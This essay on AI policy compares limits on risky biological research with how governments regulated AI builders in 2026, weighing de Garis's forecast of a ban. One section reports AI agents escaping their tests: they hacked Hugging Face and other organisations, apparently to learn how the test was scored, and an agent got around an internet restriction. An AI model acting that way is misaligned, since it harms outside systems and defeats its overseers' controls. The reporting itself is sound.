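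China jailed He Jiankui for a forbidden experiment, and most of his peers approved. This is the closest case to the legal punishment of builders that the angry Terran demands in de Garis's draft. But the rules had not deterred him, and he had worked quietly until he reached his goal. The court had to convict him of an offence designed for unlicensed doctors. China passed a more specific law after the births, much as de Garis expected a ban on artilects to follow an accident.

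The restraint may also be weaker than it looks. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or infects new hosts, to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered strain will leak and start one. The dispute became public in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka produced bird flu viruses that passed between ferrets through the air. Influenza researchers then voluntarily suspended such work for about a year.

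The US government has since intervened mainly by withholding money. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and switched to reviewing projects one by one. In May 2025 President Trump suspended the funding again by executive order and called for a stricter policy. The White House missed its own deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

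The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out in July 2026. Announcing it, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bars federal money for work on a biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission, and could seriously harm society. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, noted in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes date back to a 2004 report. He also expects the rule to exclude experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

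This is the closest match to a ban on what research might produce, because it can apply even to results the scientist did not intend. A researcher whose project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Researchers and their institutions can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for failing to recognise and report such a result. A similar rule for AI would hold builders responsible for abilities nobody planned, which are what worried de Garis about evolved machines.

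The government concedes in a footnote to the policy, however, that it would need new legislation to stop all such research, including privately funded work. Agency heads may also request a faster review for projects critical to national security if the potential benefits exceed the risks. Researchers are divided over the policy. The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules find the wording vague.

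The NIH told grant holders in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects it paused in 2025 will stay paused until it has its own detailed requirements. Officials expect to put the policy into practice in mid-November 2026.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things use one of them almost exclusively. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but no one has made a mirror bacterium, which would be built entirely from them. If someone did, immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and it could spread with little to stop it.

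In December 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life and published a 299-page technical report supporting the warning. Several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field but changed their minds after doing the analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away.

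Most of what followed has no legal force. Participants in a 2025 conference on the legacy of Asilomar signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The British research funder UKRI added the topic to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

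In late July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet articulated policy responses. That was slightly out of date. Three days earlier, the US had published a policy on pathogens that lists, in one line of a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms among the work it will not fund. Nobody knows how to make such an organism yet, and the government refused to fund the work mostly because the people best placed to do it had asked for restraint.

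Their reasoning resembles the Terran case for never running the experiment. According to a RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the first success might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible, and there would be few reliable warning signs. But the scientists who accept this argument give up very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to have no substantial benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Researchers can also keep making mirror molecules for drugs. A United Nations advisory brief published by UNU rates the risks of these molecules as low.

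### How near-human-level machines compare

A limit on research should be easier to impose and keep when it sacrifices little profit, armies have little use for the work, outsiders can see who is doing it, an alternative serves the same purpose, and the researchers themselves want the limit. The table applies these five tests, using rough judgements for the ratings.

| Research | Profit forgone | Military value | Visibility | Substitutes | Researchers' support for the limit |
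|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Small at first, later huge | Some | Fair: few laboratories, mostly on public grants | Safer bacteria, for many experiments | Strong for a pause, weak for a ban |
| Reproductive cloning | Small | Almost none | Poor in the clinic, better after a birth | Good: other fertility treatments | Strong |
| Heritable editing | Small so far | Little | Poor in the clinic, better after a birth | Good for most couples: embryo screening | Strong against present use |
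| More dangerous pathogens | Small | Some | Poor without disclosure | Partial: safer strains, surveillance | Divided |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Doubtful: hard to control | Poor, with few warning signs | Good: mirror molecules | Strong |
| Near-human-level machines | Very large | Very large | Mixed: large data centres show, their purpose may not | Partial: narrower AI systems | Divided |

The main obstacles to stopping research on near-human-level machines are their potential profit and military value. Narrower systems could replace them for some purposes, such as designing drugs or driving cars, but builders want a general machine largely because it could do many jobs at once. A government's main advantage is that the research is hard to hide, at least while training the leading models requires very large computing sites.

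Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially because the features tend to occur together. For example, biologists gave up mirror bacteria readily partly because there was little to gain from them. Visibility alone seems to explain little. An illicit attempt to clone a child would be as hard to detect as He Jiankui's gene editing was, yet no cloned child has been confirmed.

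Military value looks more important. While Western biologists debated the safety of recombinant DNA in the 1970s, the Soviet Union was secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme that used the new genetic methods, though in 1972 it had signed the treaty banning such weapons. The voluntary pause among academic scientists did not restrain the Soviet military, which wanted the results.

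### Is restraint common, or only cheap?

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks technologists underestimate how often societies turn down valuable technologies. One of her examples is genetic manipulation of people. Countries hardly pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have not explicitly coordinated to avoid it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns.

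AI Impacts studied geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* puts the value at stake in these cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. For geoengineering alone, its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The list also includes genetically modified crops and fracking, which some countries rejected and others adopted. Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, though he cautions that many need much more investigation.

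The opposing view is that restraint lasts only where little money or power is at stake. The five biological cases mostly fit this view. Geoengineering and nuclear power seem to contradict it, but a technology can be worth trillions to the world and very little to whoever would have to pay for it. A cooler climate would benefit everyone, including countries that contributed nothing, so no company gives up a trillion-dollar business by forgoing geoengineering. Countries that turned against nuclear power did sacrifice investments, but they could burn coal and gas instead. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones in 1969.

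A company that stopped short of a near-human-level machine would give up revenue, and a government would give up an advantage to its rivals. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an AI Impacts post about regulating AI, adds that AI systems pay off sooner than nuclear plants, which take many years. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. The commenter thought that serious AI accidents might still turn the public towards regulation.

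Grace's examples disprove the claim that a valuable technology always gets built. They give much less support to de Garis's prediction that every country will accept a capability ceiling. Human cloning comes closest to worldwide restraint, but it offered hardly anyone money or military power. When a technology offered large gains, as genetically modified crops did, some countries held back and others went ahead. De Garis expected countries to differ like this only at first, but no case here shows a country that went ahead later giving up something so valuable to it.

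### Smart animals and smart machines

In *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, written for The Hastings Center, the University of Pennsylvania ethicist Jonathan Moreno noted that a scientist who wants to put human nerve cells into a monkey embryo faces a great deal of regulation, in part because the animal might turn out "smart". He found no regulation at the time of engineering that might lead to a machine cleverer than people, though he thought such a machine far more likely than a smart animal. An animal's skull cannot hold a human brain, and mice that learn mazes faster after genetic changes still perform within the range of mice.

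The word "none" is out of date, since several governments now regulate AI builders. The two fields still differ, but intelligence has less to do with the difference than Moreno's comparison suggests. Committees were already reviewing animal experiments for cruelty, and public funders were already deciding which ones to pay for, so both could act on a new worry. In 2015, for instance, the NIH stopped funding experiments that put human stem cells into very early animal embryos. AI builders at private companies needed no such approval. The animal rules also exist largely to protect animals that might suffer in a more human way, rather than to protect people from being outwitted. They are therefore weak evidence that governments will forbid machines out of fear of being surpassed.

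Moreno suggested requiring companies to assess the consequences before each critical step, much as drug developers submit a clinical trial for review. He doubted that a product recall would help once such a machine existed.

Biology is easier to regulate in this way because officials can let the computing go ahead and step in before the laboratory work begins. Under the US policy of 2026, scientists may generally use software to design a novel organism, because the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The prohibition applies when someone proposes to make the dangerous organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor the use of AI in such work but has not banned it. A near-human-level machine already exists once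 its builder has finished the computing, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to intervene during training or earlier.

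## What do governments forbid AI builders to do in 2026?

As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a limit on how capable an AI model may be. The European Union, China and some American states require builders to test, document or report on their models, and builders who break these rules face fines or have to withdraw a product. Two companion bills in the US Congress would set a capability limit and imprison people who recklessly exceed it, but both are still in committee.

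De Garis tied his ban to machines that approach human performance, and by some measures they have reached it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 percent in March and Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Machines do less well on longer work. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, according to Help Net Security. When Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions, the original researchers rejected both results.

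### The laws in force

| Jurisdiction | What builders must do | Capability ceiling | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test powerful models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | No | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
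| US federal government | Nothing specific to powerful models; voluntary review and audits | No | None for leaving the voluntary schemes |
| China | Pass a security assessment before offering many public services | No | Suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to powerful models; voluntary testing | No | None |

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about a month to do that many. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must evaluate it, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, and protect it against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect these duties.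 It can also demand that a company restrict or recall a model.

However, the act mostly does not restrict the experiment itself. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it exempts systems built only for military use. A company that plans to sell a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will cross the threshold, but it does not need permission to continue.

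The EU bans some uses of AI outright. For example, nobody may use AI to score citizens on their social behaviour and then treat them unfairly because of the score. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December. These rules apply even to simple programs, and none of them stops anyone from building a machine far more intelligent than any person.

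The closest thing Europe has to an upper limit on AI is in a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that accept the code's safety chapter promise not to go ahead with a model if they judge its systemic risk unacceptable, but each company sets its own criteria for what is unacceptable.

California's law, SB 53, works in a similar way. It has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Builders with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If the plan includes a promise to stop training a dangerous model, the state can fine a company that breaks the promise, but the company can change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its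 reasons. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped such a promise, a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to release a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this rule and brought the act close to California's. The final version requires builders to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also bans a use of AI. Since 2025 it has forbidden companies to provide therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

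China regulates services more than the models behind them. Rules from 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Officials are mostly concerned with what the service tells people and what data it uses. The 2023 rules do not cover a model that its builder never offers to the public. Further rules took effect in July 2026 for services that imitate human companions.

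The United Kingdom has no statute on powerful models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the companies' agreement. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill, but the government's update that month did not list a bill on the most powerful models.

AI builders everywhere must obey ordinary laws, including those against hacking. Hacking laws usually require intent, so it is hard to convict someone whose AI agent broke into a computer without being told to. No law yet imposes the punishment that de Garis's angry Terran demands for exceeding a limit on machine intelligence.

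### Self-policing in Washington

The US federal government has gone furthest in rejecting mandatory limits. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The White House has also proposed that Congress override state AI laws and create no new regulator. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed this proposal as not yet enacted.

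Outsiders could not easily tell what the June scheme involved. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in early August to clear up the confusion, but kept the resulting rules private. A coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the White House to publish them. The coalition argued that Congress needed to see the rules to write its own (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026).

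On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. They agreed to four layers of checks, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
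- an internal team that verifies that the controls work
- an outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and has problems fixed

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

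Officials met the companies in the accord again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the standards concern how a company monitors its models, so a company can meet all of them while training a machine of any intelligence.

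### Two bills that would set a ceiling

Senator Bernie Sanders announced in early September that he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for one. OpenAI began releasing Astra the same day. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas.

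Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard reports that the House bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also restrict systems that could help create such AI. People who recklessly break certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years.

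The sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, the ban would cover a machine that equals people without surpassing them, and a prosecutor could point to Brockman's remark to argue that OpenAI was already selling an illegal product.

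Neither wording specifies how to measure intelligence, a problem de Garis also left open. A regulator might test a model in 20 fields and find that it outperforms an average adult in 15, which would make it illegal because 15 is most of them. The same model might outperform the leading specialist in only four fields, so it would be legal if specialists were the standard. The sponsors would leave much of the decision about how to measure intelligence to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and a board of scientific advisers.

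The bill's temporary pause would affect builders much sooner than its permanent ban. Until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system whose training takes at least 10^25 operations, or deploy one that was not yet released. The EU uses the same figure to decide which models need extra testing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many operations. The pause would therefore stop work on models far less capable than Astra. An administration that disliked AI could also prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

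After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. The last item, if read broadly, might cover the Darwin Gödel Machine and other systems that rewrite themselves.

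The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and they compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Of the bills covered here, this one comes closest to the punishment in de Garis's draft. But twenty years is well short of the life sentence or execution that his angry Terran demands, and only one country's courts would impose it.

The bill had little chance of passing in the Congress where it was introduced. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the Republican majority had struggled to agree on even milder rules. But several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Sanders intends to reintroduce this one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders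 claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda. But Trump opposes such limits, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of each chamber.

Other bills would give the government powers over builders without setting a threshold of intelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican sponsored in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model it considered too dangerous. Companies would have to build in the means to do so, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports. S. 2938, which Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would require the Department of Energy to test advanced models and prepare options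 for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. Companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The milder Stop Rogue AI Act would only produce voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

An official who can shut down a dangerous model could in practice impose a ceiling on intelligence, one model at a time. Companies would still be free to build the next model, and the government would have to recognise the danger in time. Several AI companies might accept something like this. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent limit.

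### Stopping the buildings instead

Opponents of AI have had more success against data centres. In July 2026, Hochul signed an executive order pausing state permits for new large data centres for up to a year, citing electricity bills, water and noise. It was the first statewide pause in the United States, but the largest data centres had not been coming to New York anyway, according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a similar measure, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed. The two governors fit the pattern in the biological cases, where restraint was easiest when it required giving up little.

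Local voters have been bolder. On 3 November, 40 jurisdictions across ten states voted on data-centre restrictions, and nearly all the measures passed, according to preliminary results in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. In an NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed new data centres in their own communities. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, responded by urging Democrats to make data centres pay their full electricity costs and disclose how much water they use. Such laws might satisfy people who worry about their bills, but they would not address fears of superhuman machines.

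Sanders has tried to join the two concerns in one bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. It opens with warnings from AI leaders about human extinction and mass unemployment, and would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have either server racks that use unusually large amounts of power or liquid cooling.

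The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising anyone's electricity bill, worsening climate change or taking public subsidies. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. These conditions are so demanding that the moratorium could last many years. The bill would probably slow companies down, but it sets no limit on the AI they may build. They could continue training in their existing data centres, and better methods let them get more from the same chips.

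A less noticed part of the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. This resembles the embargo that de Garis expected Terran countries to impose. The ban would apply to nearly every country from the first day, because hardly any has such laws.

Support in Congress has grown, though from a low base. Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported on 1 July that a House committee was about to vote on energy rules for data centres and that a moratorium was not being considered. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of senior and newly elected House Democrats called for the moratorium outside the Capitol on 17 November, two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers. The group included Jim McGovern,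 the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree of Maine. McGovern had sponsored the House version from the start, so his presence doesn't show that the party leadership has changed its position.

### What the machines did in 2026

De Garis's claim that accidents would lead governments to ban further progress also had a first test in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to stay inside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The first layer of the White House accord covers this kind of danger with a request that companies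 watch for models that hack other systems.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Other intrusions that came to light from July onwards involved Australia's Medicare portal and a test at Google. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer.

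These incidents partly fit de Garis's prediction. Clever machines did do something seriously wrong, outside the home. But he imagined accidents that would hurt ordinary people directly, whereas the 2026 intrusions damaged trust and computer systems, and no deaths have been reported.

### Who stopped what

The companies halted more work on their own than any government required. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had safeguards it trusted. Reuters, citing the Wall Street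 Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Every company chose when to stop and can choose when to start again. Investors and customers had also seen the incidents, so caution may have been good business. But the pauses weaken the common argument that no builder can stop while its rivals continue, at least for stops of a few weeks.

Officials responded mostly with inquiries and talks. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House had drafted the kill-switch bill. In September, Hawley opened a Senate probe of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Late that month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. According to a September Axios report, that investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the Hugging Face attack may have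 intensified it but cannot have caused it. Baker Botts presents the investigation as part of growing pressure after the breaches. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies might use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology. The channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked a target in the other, but it does not limit what either country may build. The accord followed four days later.

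On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Baker Botts, they will consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. The force is similar to the national advisory boards that de Garis predicted, and he expected little of them. It must also keep the United States ahead in AI, so it may recommend even less than he expected.

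### Were the incidents too mild?

2026 may be too early to test the forecast. De Garis expected a ban only after machines had hurt people, and perhaps only after several incidents. Laws can also take longer than five months. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime more than two years after He Jiankui announced the birth of the twins. On this reading, the September bills are an early sign. Sanders explicitly based his case on companies losing control of their products, and before the summer no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban.

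Governments may instead prefer oversight to prohibition, and might still prefer it after a worse accident. The best evidence is that the incidents changed federal policy so little. Trump had a voluntary scheme in June, before the disclosures, and another in September, after them. Crowell & Moring describes the second as a step towards lighter regulation. His reason was rivalry between countries, which de Garis also gave as the reason military powers would go on funding such machines. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

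Lack of time does not fully explain this. Hochul stopped data-centre permits with a signature, and Trump suspended federal money for dangerous pathogen research by executive order in 2025. To restrain AI builders, he could at least have attached conditions to federal contracts or asked Congress for emergency powers. He chose the accord while the leading companies were pausing voluntarily, which may have made a compulsory pause seem unnecessary.

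Still, this evidence comes mainly from one administration, and its successor could decide differently. The EU already had its testing rules when the incidents happened, so its failure to add a ban within months is weak evidence of what it would do after a disaster. The evidence that governments prefer oversight is strong for Washington in 2026 but only suggestive elsewhere.

The two readings are also compatible, because a mild accident may be enough to bring about audits, while a ban may require a deadly one. The events of 2026 are evidence against a simpler version of the forecast, in which governments forbid further progress once machines perform near the human level and have begun to escape control. Both had happened by September, and governments still allowed the experiments. De Garis himself expects a ban only after machines hurt people. His forecast would be in serious doubt if machines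 did so repeatedly and governments still asked only for better audits.

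## Who sides with the builders, who opposes them, and where do states stand?

De Garis expected the argument over intelligent machines to divide people into Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs. All three groups exist in 2026, but each is small. Most builders want cures, profits or military strength rather than a successor to humanity, and most opponents would let development resume once it was safe. Some heads of AI companies have asked for limits on their own industry. Governments want the revenue and the weapons, but they also face worried voters and could themselves lose control of the machines.

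### Builders who would accept a successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came very close to de Garis's idea of a Cosmist. In *Mind Children* (1988), he looked forward to machines taking over from people. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give such machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought of them as humanity's children, so humanity would in a sense live on through them.

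But Moravec did not predict the war that de Garis expected. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) compared the two men in an online post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. Both expected the builders to leave for space while their opponents kept the Earth. Moravec thought this would bring stability for a time, because the machines would leave the Earth alone while their skills matured. De Garis thought the Terrans would go after the builders. So even if the Cosmists are as committed as de Garis says, there will be a war only if the Terrans pursue them into space.

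Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is a more recent example. In 2023 he said that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI but not fear it. He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
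2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Most of this argument depends on its first step. If states could agree on a capability ceiling and enforce it, researchers would have to stop there, and the third step would fail. The argument shows at most that succession will happen, so Sutton needs a separate reason to welcome it. He says people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

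Effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological growth, stated in a 2022 founding text that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Nobody seems to have measured how many builders share this view.

### Builders with more ordinary aims

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Both men promise benefits to people, so a machine that replaced people would defeat their purpose.

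In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. He warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of machines that improve themselves. He also asked the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

De Garis, though, defines a Cosmist as anyone who wants humanity to build artilects and accepts the risk. A company that hopes to cure cancer, and goes ahead despite a one-in-ten chance of disaster, is as much a Cosmist as Moravec. The Terrans would have the same reason to fear both. But the company might settle for narrower machines, or stop if all its rivals did, whereas someone who wants a successor would have to abandon their whole goal. De Garis's Cosmists fight rather than give up, and few builders have shown that commitment.

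### Why builders ask for restraint

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale technological risks, circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. He had also co-founded Neuralink, partly so that people with brain implants could keep pace with AI. He has therefore sided in part with each of de Garis's three camps.

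By 2026, builders were making such requests themselves, in a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry".

According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together.

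A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but if it slows down alone, its rivals overtake it. It therefore has good reason to ask for a limit that applies to everyone while it keeps building. This also fits Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own promise to pause.

A less flattering explanation is that the leading companies want rules that newcomers cannot afford, as the chairman of the FTC has warned. Amodei's first step is some evidence against this, because it burdens Anthropic before anyone else. His second step is easier to suspect, because leaders who agreed to slow down together would keep their positions relative to one another and would want the agreement to bind newcomers too.

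In de Garis's story, governments impose limits on builders who resist them. In 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked for a slower pace and President Trump opposed it. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report republished by The Pulse of NH.

### A ban, a pause or ordinary regulation

Sanders and the small protest group Stop AI want a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt because they expect any superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. They don't object to superhuman machines as such, and in 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to create one. Other critics want only testing, audits or liability, which would let companies keep building.

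The best-known demand is FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the first signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

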